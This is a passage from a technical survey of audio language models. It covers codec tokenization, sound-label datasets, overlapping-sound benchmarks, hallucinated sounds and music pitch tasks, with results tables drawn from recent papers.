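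The first token gives the rough position, and each later one makes a smaller correction. So an engineer can drop the last few codebooks to save space, and the sound gets worse only gradually.

### How many tokens a second of sound needs

The token rate is the number of frames per second times the number of codebooks. English speech at about 150 words a minute comes to 2.5 words a second. Codecs need far more tokens than that, even for speech. *CleanCodec* (2026) describes a speech-only codec that uses 12.5 tokens a second in its most compressed version and 62.5 in its least compressed.

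Music needs more tokens per second than speech. MusicGen, a music generator Meta released in 2023, uses a version of the company's EnCodec codec with 50 frames a second and four codebooks, which gives 200 tokens a second. *Rethinking Music Tokenization* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) presents MuSeC, a music codec with 25 frames a second and 17 tokens per frame, or 425 tokens a second.

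| Representation | Per second | For 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| English speech, written out | 2.5 words | 75 words |
| CleanCodec, most compressed (speech) | 12.5 tokens | 375 tokens |
| MusicGen's codec | 50 × 4 = 200 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| MuSeC | 25 × 17 = 425 tokens | 12,750 tokens |
| EnCodec with 32 codebooks | 75 × 32 = 2,400 tokens | 72,000 tokens |

Representing sound with 200 tokens a second compresses it by a factor of more than 200. Each token identifies one of 2,048 entries, which takes 11 bits, so a second of sound takes 2,200 bits. Storing the same second as 32,000 measurements of 16 bits each would take 512,000 bits.

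For a language model, though, 6,000 tokens is a long sequence. Seventy-five English words make roughly 100 text tokens, so the music is about 60 times as long. Standard language models compare every position with all earlier ones, and that part of the work grows with the square of the length, so the music requires about 3,600 times as much of it. MusicGen reduces this by predicting the four codebooks in parallel, which cuts the number of steps to about 1,500, but it still has to predict all 6,000 tokens well.

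### Semantic and acoustic tokens

The tokens described so far are acoustic tokens, which keep the detail needed to rebuild the waveform. To get semantic tokens, researchers usually start from an encoder such as WavLM, which was trained to fill in hidden stretches of unlabelled speech. They take the vectors from one layer, group them into perhaps a thousand clusters, and use each vector's cluster number as its token. Other semantic tokenizers are trained directly on speech recognition.

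The name "semantic tokens" is misleading for speech because, as Mousavi and colleagues point out, these tokens mostly capture speech sounds, not meanings. When they rebuilt speech from clustered WavLM tokens, a recogniser got 4.3% of the words wrong, compared with 2.8% on the original recordings, but similarity to the original speaker's voice fell to 0.35 on a scale where the original scores 1. Such tokens would keep the words of the woman's question about the oven but lose much of the sound of her voice.

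Many recent codecs combine the two kinds, an idea that Modrzejewski and colleagues trace to Google's AudioLM. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version on speech in *STACodec*. They used a semantic token as the first code in each frame of an eight-codebook RVQ codec, leaving the other seven codes to encode the remaining error. The word error rate of a small recogniser trained on the tokens fell from 40.6% to 9.3%. PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6, fell from 3.88 to 3.58. For speech translation, the gain in recognition far outweighs this loss of quality.

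This trade-off works less well for other sounds. Mousavi and colleagues trained several codecs on the same speech recordings and tested them on music. On ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of perceived quality from 1 to 5, an RVQ codec scored 4.21, while one built on clustered speech vectors scored 2.82. Neither was trained on music, so the lack of music can't explain the difference. The clustered vectors had lost information the decoder needed. *UniAudio-Token* (2026) tries to add general sound to semantic speech tokenizers, which suggests that their developers now see this loss as a defect.

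### Why more codebooks can make a model worse

More codebooks nearly always improve the rebuilt sound. It seems natural that they would also help a model that uses the tokens, but often they don't. Mousavi and colleagues tested EnCodec with 2, 8 and 32 codebooks:

| Measure | 2 codebooks | 8 codebooks | 32 codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of rebuilt music (ViSQOL) | 4.05 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| Word error rate, clean English | 12.7% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
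| Identifying environmental sounds | 34.8% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Identifying music genre | 70.3% | 54.7% | 39.7% |
| Separating instruments (improvement in decibels) | 1.5 | 2.0 | −11.7 |

Eight codebooks work best for three of the four tasks, but even eight are too many for genre. A genre classifier with 32 codebooks does worse than one with two because it has to learn, from a small dataset, to ignore 30 extra layers of ever finer corrections, which carry little information about genre and look close to random. It still has all the information that the smaller classifier has, because RVQ works in order and the first two tokens are the same however many follow. Mousavi and colleagues also attribute the decline to the added complexity and the redundancy of later codebooks.

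Music generation is a partial exception. For everyday sounds, models using the single-codebook codec WavTokenizer generated some of the best clips, although the codec rebuilt existing sounds poorly. For music, they generated the worst clips on most measures. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that harmony and rhythm need the extra detail of higher sampling rates and several codebooks. That seems likely, but the codec that usually did best in their text-to-music tests was MusicGen's, which uses only 200 tokens a second. It outperformed codecs that use 600 or more. It was also the only codec trained purely on music, which may matter as much as the detail.

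### What the codec has heard before

To isolate the effect of training data, Mousavi and colleagues trained the same RVQ codec separately on 1,000 hours each of speech, general audio and music, and also on all three sets combined. The results below are for 16 kHz audio. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) compares the rebuilt waveform with the original point by point. Higher is better in every column.

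| Training data | Speech (PESQ) | General audio (SDR) | Music (SDR) | Music (ViSQOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2.59 | −4.1 | 0.5 | 4.21 |
| General audio | 2.02 | −0.6 | 5.8 | 4.21 |
| Music | 2.00 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 4.13 |
| All three | 2.43 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 4.12 |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that quality is consistently highest when the training and test sounds match. Their results support this for speech, and for music when measured by SDR. But the music-trained codec also had the best SDR on general audio, and the speech-trained codec scored at least as well as the music-trained one on music when measured by ViSQOL. Small shifts in the waveform that nobody would hear lower SDR, while ViSQOL may not reflect damage that a musician would notice. Without a listening test, it is hard to say which measure better matches what people hear. The codec trained on everything was usually close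 to the best, which matters for the later choice between one model and several specialists.

SQ-Codec, another codec in the benchmark, isn't useful evidence on this question because its training data is unclear. *Discrete Audio Tokens* describes it as trained only on speech in both the text and the overview of tokenizers, but the benchmark label lists speech, music and general audio. The original paper, *SimpleSpeech* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports training on read English speech at 16 kHz, and the follow-up, *SimpleSpeech 2* (2024), does the same. However, the original codec had 5 million parameters and the benchmarked one has 23.5 million, so they are different models and may have been trained on different data.

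The meaning of SQ-Codec's results depends on whether it was trained only on speech or also on music and general audio. It scored 4.34 on ViSQOL for music, almost level with EnCodec at three times the token rate. That would be striking for a codec trained only on speech, but unremarkable for one trained on all three. The text also says that SQ-Codec had the poorest waveform scores on music and general audio, but in the results WavTokenizer has a lower SDR on both.

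Birdsong gives a clearer example of failure. *Can Tokens Compete?* (2026) passed wildlife recordings through a version of WavTokenizer that, by the paper's account, was trained on human speech. A bird-sound model then identified the right species only 9% of the time. Low calls and dog barks, which resemble speech, survived better than high bird calls. The sampling rate alone probably doesn't explain the loss, because this codec works at 24 kHz and can in principle represent frequencies up to 12,000 hertz. A codec with few tokens also learns to use them for the kinds of sound it was trained on.

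### What counts as content in music

It is fairly clear that semantic tokens for speech should keep the words, but much less clear what they should keep for music. Melody, chord sequence, genre and mood could all count as content, and most earlier music codecs used a definition of content taken from speech.

Chen and colleagues examined three existing encoders trained on music and, for comparison, the speech encoder WavLM. For every layer of each encoder, they trained small predictors for tasks such as naming the key, following the beat, identifying chords, tagging the style, recognising emotion and transcribing lyrics. The scores show which layers make each kind of information easiest to find.

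In the music encoders, performance on key, beat and chords tended to peak in the earlier layers. It peaked in the middle or deeper layers for tags, genre and emotion, and kept improving with depth for lyrics. WavLM did worse than the music encoders on all the tasks that Chen and colleagues plotted, including lyrics. The lyrics result is surprising for a speech encoder, though sung words have stretched vowels and overlap with instruments.

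Chen and colleagues use this pattern to define key, beat and chords as "acoustic" content, and tags, genre, emotion and lyrics as "semantic" content. The definition reflects where neural networks store information, not what matters in music, so chords count as acoustic even though a musician might consider them closer to the substance of a piece than its genre. The definition has the advantage that anyone can measure it, though different encoders could divide the content differently.

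MuSeC follows this division. In each frame, one semantic token comes from clustering the sixth layer of a music encoder into 2,048 groups. Sixteen RVQ codebooks then supply the acoustic tokens. Chen and colleagues trained the acoustic part after fixing the semantic part, so that it would learn to fill in what was missing. Their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives these scores, where higher is better except in the last column:

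| Representation | Chords | Style tags | Lyrics | Rebuilt sound (PESQ) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors, layer 6 | 0.542 | – | – | – | – |
| Semantic token only | 0.171 | 0.891 | 0.499 | – | – |
| Acoustic tokens only | 0.360 | 0.850 | 0.317 | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| Both | 0.365 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 2.20 | 1.7 |

Clustering destroyed most of the chord information but barely affected the tags. Adding the acoustic tokens restored about half of the lost chord accuracy, with almost no harm to lyrics. The two kinds of token seem to carry different information, which is the best evidence for the design. Sound quality also fell much less than it did for speech in Zhang and colleagues' work, although PESQ was made for telephone speech and is a rough guide to music.

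The perplexity figures call for more caution. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has for the next token, so 1.7 means that the token is highly predictable. But Chen and colleagues measured it only on the first token of each frame, which is semantic in one system and acoustic in the other. They dismiss a rival codec's even lower perplexity, arguing that its tokens are trivially easy to predict, but that objection partly applies to MuSeC's semantic token too.

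Even at 425 tokens a second, MuSeC's chord accuracy stays a third below that of the continuous vectors it started from. This is a good reason to keep the vectors in a system that only listens. A system that also produces sound can use one representation for input and another for output. The model released with *Unified Audio Schema*, for example, takes in 12.5 encoder frames a second and writes 25 discrete tokens a second from a codebook of 8,192. It can take in speech, tone of voice and other sounds, but the decoder for its output tokens rebuilds speech.

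## Recognising and describing everyday sounds

A speech recogniser has one job, which is to write down the words. Recognising other sounds is a group of jobs, and most systems do only some of them. For the kitchen recording, good answers might look like this:

| Task | Possible answer | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: which sounds the clip contains | Speech, music, alarm, child | Mean average precision |
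| Detection: when each sound starts and stops | Alarm, seconds 6–20 | Overlap with the true times |
| Captioning: a description in a sentence | "A woman calls out over a radio while an alarm beeps" | Similarity to reference captions |
| Localisation: where each source is | Alarm behind the microphone, to the left | Error in degrees |
| Scene understanding: what the sounds mean together | Something may be burning | Share of questions answered correctly |

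Average precision measures how well a tagger ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't. For the class "alarm", the tagger sorts all clips by the probability it assigns to an alarm. For each clip that contains an alarm, the scorer calculates the fraction of alarm clips among all clips ranked up to and including it. Average precision is the mean of these fractions. If the only two alarm clips rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes.

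For detection, a common score divides the time that the predicted and true intervals share by the total time they cover. If the alarm sounds from second 6 to second 20 and a system reports 8 to 20, it scores 12/14, or 86%. The best recent models do well when there is only one interval to find. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 82.2% on a test of this kind, 10.4 points above the next-best system.

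Localisation usually needs at least two microphones, because the main clue is that sound reaches the nearer one first. For microphones d metres apart and a distant source at angle θ from straight ahead, the delay is

Δt = d · sin θ / c,

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With 20 centimetres between the microphones, the delay is at most 0.58 milliseconds, or about nine measurements at 16 kHz. A single-channel recording contains no such delay. Most of the tests below therefore leave location out, though researchers have begun to write spatial questions about real homes, as in *RMS-AQA* (2026).

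### What transcription has and sound labels lack

Transcription uses a fixed alphabet, so two people who transcribe "¿Apagaste el horno?" will write nearly the same thing, and a reader can mark any difference as an error. Sounds have no such alphabet, so somebody has to draw up a list of classes, and any list leaves some sounds out.

There is also no agreed level of detail. "Alarm", "smoke alarm" and "repeated high beeps" are all correct for the kitchen example, and the best one depends on who is asking. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested the effect of detail on 2,242 everyday clips, scoring the same answers against 11 broad categories, such as "siren", and 23 finer types, such as "police siren". It used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of a model's reports that are right and recall R is the share of true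 cases it finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models, scored 85.6% on the categories and 56.7% on the types. Part of that drop may come from distinctions that are hard for people too, such as which surface someone is knocking on.

The third missing feature is a strict order. A transcript follows the order in which words are spoken. In the kitchen, the song, the alarm and the two voices overlap, so a caption can start with any of them. A caption that mentions the alarm first may be as accurate as one that mentions the woman first, but an automatic comparison with a single reference caption can still give them different scores.

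### AudioSet and its labels

Much of the field depends on AudioSet, which Google released in 2017. It contains about two million excerpts from YouTube videos, most ten seconds long, with labels from 527 classes. The classes form a hierarchy, so "snake" has the subclasses "hiss" and "rattle". *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification* (Hershey, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, describes several problems with the labels.

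The first is timing, because a label applies to a whole clip even if the sound lasts half a second. A model trained on short slices of a clip labelled "hiccup" will often learn to label silence or some other sound as a hiccup.

Many labels are also missing, because annotators only confirmed or rejected the 2 to 15 labels that software proposed for each clip. Training usually treats every other class as absent, so if the software did not propose "alarm" for a clip that contains one, the model learns that the sound is not an alarm. *Addressing Missing Labels in Large-Scale Sound Event Recognition* (2020) presents a method that finds labels that are probably missing and ignores them during training. Most of the improvement came from ignoring a tiny share of the missing labels, which suggests that a few of them cause much of the harm.

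The hierarchy can also cause the same sound to have different labels in different clips. Google intended "snake" only for snake sounds that fit neither of its subclasses, but an annotator who heard hissing and saw only the proposed label "snake" would naturally confirm it.

The classes also vary greatly in size, from about a million examples of "speech" to about a hundred of "toothbrush". But more examples or cleaner labels don't guarantee a better result. *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) compared a tagger's precision with the share of labels that experts had found correct. Only 40% of the harpsichord labels were correct, yet the tagger's average precision was 75% for harpsichords and just 8% for hiccups, whose labels were all correct. The label figures are rough because the experts checked only about ten clips per class. A harpsichord is probably easier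 to learn from clip-level labels than a hiccup because it may play through the whole clip.

Hershey and colleagues measured the benefit of better labels. For about 67,000 training clips, roughly 4% of the total, annotators marked the start and end of every sound they noticed to within about a tenth of a second. They found 3.5 classes per clip, compared with 2.4 in the original labels. A second annotator reviewed each set of labels. The researchers planned to repeat the review until nobody made changes, but even five rounds rarely produced complete agreement. Music was even harder to label. Marking every instrument in an ensemble took so much work that the researchers merged all instruments and genres into a single "music" label.

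They then took a classifier trained on the original labels and trained it further on a mixture of old and new ones. Its score, d′, rose from 1.13 to 1.39. This measure is defined by

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random clip with the sound above a random clip without it, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The improvement corresponds to a rise in that chance from about 79% to 84%, on a test that deliberately used easily confused sounds. Precise timing accounted for 0.11 of the gain in d′ and everything else about the new labels for 0.15. So the missing and inconsistent labels mattered at least as much as the missing times.

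### Training on captions instead of transcripts

Most audio language models avoid the shortage of good sound labels by learning mainly from speech, which is plentiful and easy to transcribe. *MiDashengLM* (2025), which presents an open model from Xiaomi, argues against this, mainly because it wastes data. A pipeline that turns internet audio into training data for speech recognition throws away music, background noise and pauses. Training on transcripts of the remaining speech doesn't reward the model for learning the speaker's age or mood, or whether the room echoes.

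A second objection is that transcription is too easy. The words follow the audio in order, so a model can match each stretch of sound to a few letters without understanding the whole scene. *MiDashengLM* supports this with training curves that show a much lower loss (the average error in predicting the next token) for transcripts than for captions. This is weak evidence, because captions could also be harder to predict simply because their writers could have chosen many other words.

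The alternative is a "general caption", which covers speech, music and other sounds in a sentence or two. One example describes a man speaking in English about entering a city and a village, with a vehicle running. The Xiaomi team made 38,000 hours of such data by running specialised models over a large video collection. These models tagged sounds every two seconds, transcribed speech with Whisper, and estimated things like emotion, musical style and echo. The language model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a caption from their results.

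The team trained an encoder on these captions and compared it with the encoder of Whisper-Large v3. For each task, they trained only a small classifier on top. The caption-trained encoder won 18 of 22 tasks. Higher is better in this selection:

| Task | Caption-trained encoder | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing read English | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Identifying the language | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Identifying the speaker | 73.3 | 24.8 |
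| Detecting household sounds | 53.7 | 22.6 |
| Classifying environmental sounds | 94.3 | 62.5 |

The pattern fits the argument well, since all four of Whisper's wins involve speech. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions. The Xiaomi encoder had already learned to fill in hidden parts of general audio before its training on captions, so some of its advantage with household sounds probably comes from that earlier training.

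The complete model, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, is less clearly successful. On MMAU, a broad multiple-choice test, it averaged 66.3%, against 65.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 64.3% for Kimi-Audio, both of which use encoders based on Whisper. On clean read English, its word error rate was 3.7%, against 1.7% and 1.3% for the other two. Part of that gap may come from its low rate of five vectors per second, which makes it fast but leaves little detail for each word. Its largest wins should also be treated with caution. It named 52% of the sounds in one video collection correctly, against 1% and 2% for the other two, but the test gave the models no list of allowed labels, so a reasonable description could be marked wrong for not matching the expected label.

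Even with captions, the model still depends on older data. The software that tags sounds for the captions uses AudioSet's classes, so the captions may omit sounds that aren't on that list. After the caption stage, about 90% of the model's training data is speech recognition data. *MiDashengLM* therefore makes a good case for adding general captions, but not for dropping transcripts.

### When sounds overlap

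Sound waves add up. If s is the woman's voice and n is everything else in the kitchen, the microphone records s + n, and nothing in the recording marks which part came from which source. Several sounds at once are called polyphony, and for speech recognition they are a nuisance. Engineers often deal with it by adding noise to training recordings while keeping the transcripts unchanged. This pushes the recogniser f towards

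f(s + n) ≈ f(s).

A speech model learns to give the same output whether or not an alarm is beeping. If the encoder's vectors also become the same in both cases, a language model that reads them cannot detect the alarm.

Yin and Choi (2025), in *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?*, built a test called SSEU-Bench that measures both abilities on the same recordings. They mixed clean speech with real background recordings from homes, streets, shops and stations. The 18 kinds of sound include ringing alarm bells, frying, running water and children's voices. They varied the relative loudness using the signal-to-noise ratio,

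SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_background),

where P is power. At 10 decibels (dB) the speech has ten times the power of the background, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. The models had to transcribe the speech, name the background sounds and identify the place. Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Then Listen*, later ran three more models on it. These are the results at 10 dB, with the original models first:

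| Model | Word error rate (lower is better) | Naming background sounds, mAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 2.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 10.4% | 33.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.3% | 31.3% |

Among the first three models, those whose transcription was less affected by background sounds were worse at naming those sounds. This would be expected if training for robust transcription makes models discard other sounds. But three models are very few, and they differ in many other ways. Qwen3-Omni has the lowest word error rate in the table and the second-best score for sounds, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

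Specialised models still did much better. Three versions of CLAP, which matches sounds with captions, averaged between 58% and 64% on background sounds across all loudness levels, while the four audio language models in the original test averaged between 27% and 38%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because CLAP chose from the 18 classes, whereas the language models answered in their own words and another model judged how close those words were to each class.

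Asking for several tasks at once caused further losses. When Qwen2-Audio had to transcribe, name the sounds and identify the place in one answer, its score for sounds fell from 33.4% to 16.5%. Step-Audio 2 Mini transcribed slightly better but got worse at naming sounds and identifying the place. Telling it to work through the tasks in steps recovered about 4 points on sounds.

### Separating the tracks first

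*Focus Then Listen* tries to remove the conflict before the audio reaches the model. A separation network splits the recording into a speech track and a track with everything else. A language model reads the user's request and decides which track it concerns. The system then mixes that track with some of the original:

enhanced = α · chosen track + (1 − α) · original,

with α = 0.5 for speech and 0.9 for other sounds. The original is there to cover up damage from the separation.

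This helps most with background sounds. With speech and background equally loud, Audio Flamingo 3's score for naming sounds rose from 31.0% to 38.2%, nearly the 38.8% it reached with no speech. Qwen3-Omni's rose from 34.8% to 40.3%. The gains for speech were smaller. With the background 10 dB louder than the voice, Audio Flamingo 3's word error rate fell from 27.5% to 25.4%.

Yin and colleagues compared three separation networks and found that cleaner separation didn't always improve transcription. The network that scored best on a standard measure of separation gave worse transcripts than a slightly less thorough one. In most conditions, the third network, which can generate sound that wasn't in the recording, gave worse transcripts than using no separation.

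Choosing the track was also difficult. On a set of reasoning questions about non-speech sounds, the smaller of two language models chose "both" every time, which leaves the recording unchanged. The larger one, ChatGPT 5.2, chose correctly 48% of the time. At the hardest setting, its choices raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 34.6% to 38.5%, but that is a difference of only five answers out of 130.

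A more basic limit is that the method doesn't help when the right choice is "both". If someone asks whether anything is wrong in the kitchen, for example, the answer depends on the alarm and on the woman's question about the oven.

### Mentioning the sound at all

A model may be able to identify a background sound and still leave it out of its answer. Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026), in *SCENEBench*, separated these two failures. They laid environmental sounds under recorded dialogue to make 4,000 clips and first asked five models to describe everything they could hear. Later they asked each model to pick the background sound from four options, where guessing gives 25%. They repeated both questions with 20 natural recordings. All figures are percentages:

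| Model | Mentions a background sound | Picks the right one | Mentions it, natural clips | Picks it, natural clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.3 | 60.2 | 50 | 90 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.6 | 74.2 | 70 | 80 |
| Gemini | 8.6 | 30.8 | 45 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 8.0 | 60 | 70 |
| DeSTA2 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 0 | 40 |

Audio Flamingo 3 could pick out the right sound three times in four but mentioned a background sound only one time in five. In a sample of wrong answers, 75% were about the speech and left out the background. An app that used such a model to detect smoke alarms would have to ask it repeatedly and specifically about alarms.

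GPT-4o's 8% is a third of what blind guessing would score, so missing the sounds can't fully explain it. The model probably declined to choose or said it was unsure, which counted as wrong. The natural clips were easier, partly because their background sounds often came before or after the speech instead of during it. There were only 20 of these clips, though, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 87%. The models are also old now, and the paper gives Gemini's version as 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another.

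*SCENEBench* also has a "noise localization" task, but it tests changes in volume. Iyer and colleagues made sounds grow louder, grow quieter or pulse, and asked five models how the listener was moving relative to the source. Qwen2-Audio scored 57% and GPT-4o 49%, while the other three did no better than the 33% expected from guessing. On natural recordings, the five models averaged 15%.

Isolated human noises were easier. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised over 90% of coughs, cries, laughs and sneezes but none of the 214 yawns, so a high average can hide a class that a model never gets right.

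### Working out what the sounds mean together

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Sounds to Scenes*, wrote questions that depend on combining speech with the sounds around it. For example, "It's time to go" means something different after a school bell than during a siren. GPT-4o drafted scripts with a background, some speech and a few sudden sounds. The researchers then combined synthetic voices with real recordings to make clips of up to 30 seconds. People checked both the scripts and the finished clips. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

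The four tasks are to decide whether the sounds support or contradict what someone says, to identify what caused something, to work out who the speakers are, and to predict how the conclusion would change if a sound were different. Scores are percentages correct:

| System | Support or contradict | Identify the cause | Speakers' roles | Changed sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 74.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
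| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.3 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.2 | 68.9 | 63.5 | 74.5 |
| Audio description + GPT-4o | 63.0 | 59.7 | 55.0 | 68.5 |
| Transcript + GPT-4o | 59.8 | 41.8 | 52.5 | 58.1 |

The bottom row shows how well a model can do with only the words, even on questions written to require other sounds. Its gap with GPT-4o Audio is largest for identifying causes, at 29 points, which makes sense because the cause is often a sound that nobody mentions. A written description of the sounds closes some of the gap, as it did on the broader benchmarks discussed earlier.

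*From Sounds to Scenes* tests how much Qwen2.5-Omni relies on each layer of sound by replacing layers with noise. Averaged over the four tasks, the model's accuracy was 60.0% with everything present, 59.2% without the background, 54.7% without the sudden sounds and 29.1% without the speech. The model therefore relies mostly on speech, somewhat on sudden sounds and hardly at all on the background. These results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that performance collapses if any one layer is missing. With every layer replaced by noise, accuracy was 22.2%, so the wording of the questions doesn't give the answers away.

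The study has no human scores, so the gap between the best systems and human performance is hard to judge. One of its error examples is close to the kitchen recording. The question was which sound interrupted someone's cooking, and the correct answer was a kettle. The model chose a smoke detector, with the explanation that its loud beep would be more disruptive. There was no smoke detector in the audio, though it would be a sensible guess about kitchens in general.

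### Naming sounds that are not there

Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026) divides them into four types. A model can give a real sound the wrong quality, attribute it to the wrong source, fill in what usually happens in such a place, or invent a sound with no basis in the recording. The smoke detector is mostly an example of the third type. However, the types overlap, and it is often unclear from the answer alone which one occurred.

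*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with 5,720 questions about speech, music and other sounds. One set of yes-or-no questions is about sounds that are in the clip, and another is about randomly chosen sounds that aren't. The two sets are especially useful together because a model that always answers yes would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

| Model | Sound present, % correct | Sound absent, % correct |
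|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0 | 98.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.5 | 95.3 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.0 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1 | 78.2 |

Kimi-Audio scores very well in the first column, but its average over the two columns is 50%, no better than answering yes every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer, and refusals count as errors, so its scores are a poor measure of what it can recognise. Qwen2.5-Omni did well in both columns, which shows that audio language models don't have to be biased towards yes.

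The clips come from FSD50K. According to *FSD50K* (2020), the collection's main labelling problem is that some sounds in the clips have no label. A sound chosen as a "random absent sound" could therefore be in the clip. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by having people check every question in three rounds.

Newer models' answers still give little indication of when they are wrong. Abdoli and colleagues examined the reasoning that four Gemini models, including 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, wrote while identifying sounds. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the wrong answers used confident language. The length of the reasoning didn't predict accuracy either. A user therefore can't tell from the wording whether an alarm the model reports is real.

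*From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes to the next word, in Audio Flamingo 3 on 495 clips. The model gave the audio similar total attention whether the sound it reported was real or invented. This finding doesn't support the common explanation that models invent sounds because they pay too little attention to the audio and too much to their own text. In one clip, the model correctly reported flowing water but also reported a bleating goat that wasn't there. It had attended to the audio for both, though at different moments.

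Sun and colleagues then retrieved the pieces of text whose internal vectors were most similar to those at the attended moments. The matching text was about water for the water sound, but suggested some other sound for the goat. This gives a way to detect invented sounds without retraining the model, by flagging any sound whose name doesn't match the text retrieved for its audio.

Removing the error is harder. When the researchers silenced the moments that led the model to report a goat and ran it again, the goat disappeared from its output, but so did the water. Their improved method spares any of those moments that also support other reported sounds and silences the rest, which reduced hallucinations in three models. But it still silences every sound in a given moment, and in the kitchen the song, the alarm and the voices overlap. If the model wrongly reports a goat and misses the alarm,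 the method can silence the alarm's beeps too, because it protects only sounds the model has reported.

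## Understanding music and singing

"Music" is a correct label for the radio in the kitchen recording, but it would be just as correct for any other song. Describing one particular song takes more terms, and the opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is enough to introduce them:

| Words | Twin- | kle | twin- | kle | lit- | tle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | F♯4 | F♯4 | C♯5 | C♯5 | D♯5 | D♯5 | C♯5 |
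| Frequency (hertz) | 370 | 370 | 554 | 554 | 622 | 622 | 554 |
| Change in semitones | – | 0 | +7 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Length in beats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Pitch is how high a note sounds, which depends mainly on how many times a second the sound wave repeats. Music software numbers the notes so that A4, at 440 hertz, is number 69. Note number m then has the frequency

f = 440 · 2^((m − 69)/12).

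Each step of m is one semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, and raises the frequency by about 6%. An interval is the number of semitones between two notes. A singer can transpose a tune by starting lower and keeping the same intervals. Every frequency in the table then changes, but people still recognise the tune.

A chord is several notes sounding at once. F♯, A♯ and C♯ form a major chord, and lowering the middle note by a semitone makes it minor. The key is the set of notes a piece mainly uses, together with the note on which the music sounds finished, here F♯. The beat is the pulse people tap along to, and the meter is how beats are grouped, such as in threes or fours. Timbre is what distinguishes a piano from a violin when both play the same note equally loudly. Structure is the order of the sections. "Twinkle" has an opening, a contrasting middle and a repeat of the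 opening.

A transcript of the lyrics keeps only the top row of the table. The "ABC Song" has the same tune as "Twinkle", so the same music can produce two transcripts with no words in common. A transcript can also lose the music's structure. In "Twinkle", the opening words return with the opening tune, but in the "ABC Song" the tune returns with new words.

### From single notes to whole pieces

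Researchers usually treat identifying each of these properties as a separate task. Note transcription lists the pitch, start and end of every note. Chord recognition names the chord in each stretch of music, and beat tracking lists the times of the beats. Instrument recognition names what is playing, and structure analysis finds the sections and marks which ones repeat. Answering a question about a piece, such as whether the last chorus is in a higher key, can require several of these tasks.

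Finding the pitch of one note is fairly easy. A program compares the waveform with a delayed copy of itself and finds the delay at which they match. For F♯4, that delay is about 2.7 milliseconds, or 1/370 of a second.

Chords are harder because each note also contains harmonics, which are weaker tones at multiples of its frequency. One standard method gives every candidate frequency f a score,

S(f) = X(f) + X(2f)/2 + X(3f)/3 + X(4f)/4,

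where X is the strength of the sound at a given frequency. But the third harmonic of F♯4 is at 1,110 hertz and the second harmonic of C♯5 is at 1,109. When the two notes sound together, the program has no simple way to tell which one that energy belongs to.

Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PitchBench*, compared five audio language models with two specialised pitch programs on 28 tasks, using computer-generated notes. One program uses methods like those above, and the other, Basic Pitch, is a small neural network. All figures are percentages:

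| Task | Basic Pitch | Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single note | 98.7 | 91.6 | 14.9 |
| List the notes of a sequence | 99.6 | 86.5 | 18.2 |
| Interval between successive notes | 97.5 | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| Interval between simultaneous notes | 62.1 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Type of chord | 77.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Name every note in a chord | 61.0 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of all 28 tasks | 75.2 | 53.9 | 19.8 |

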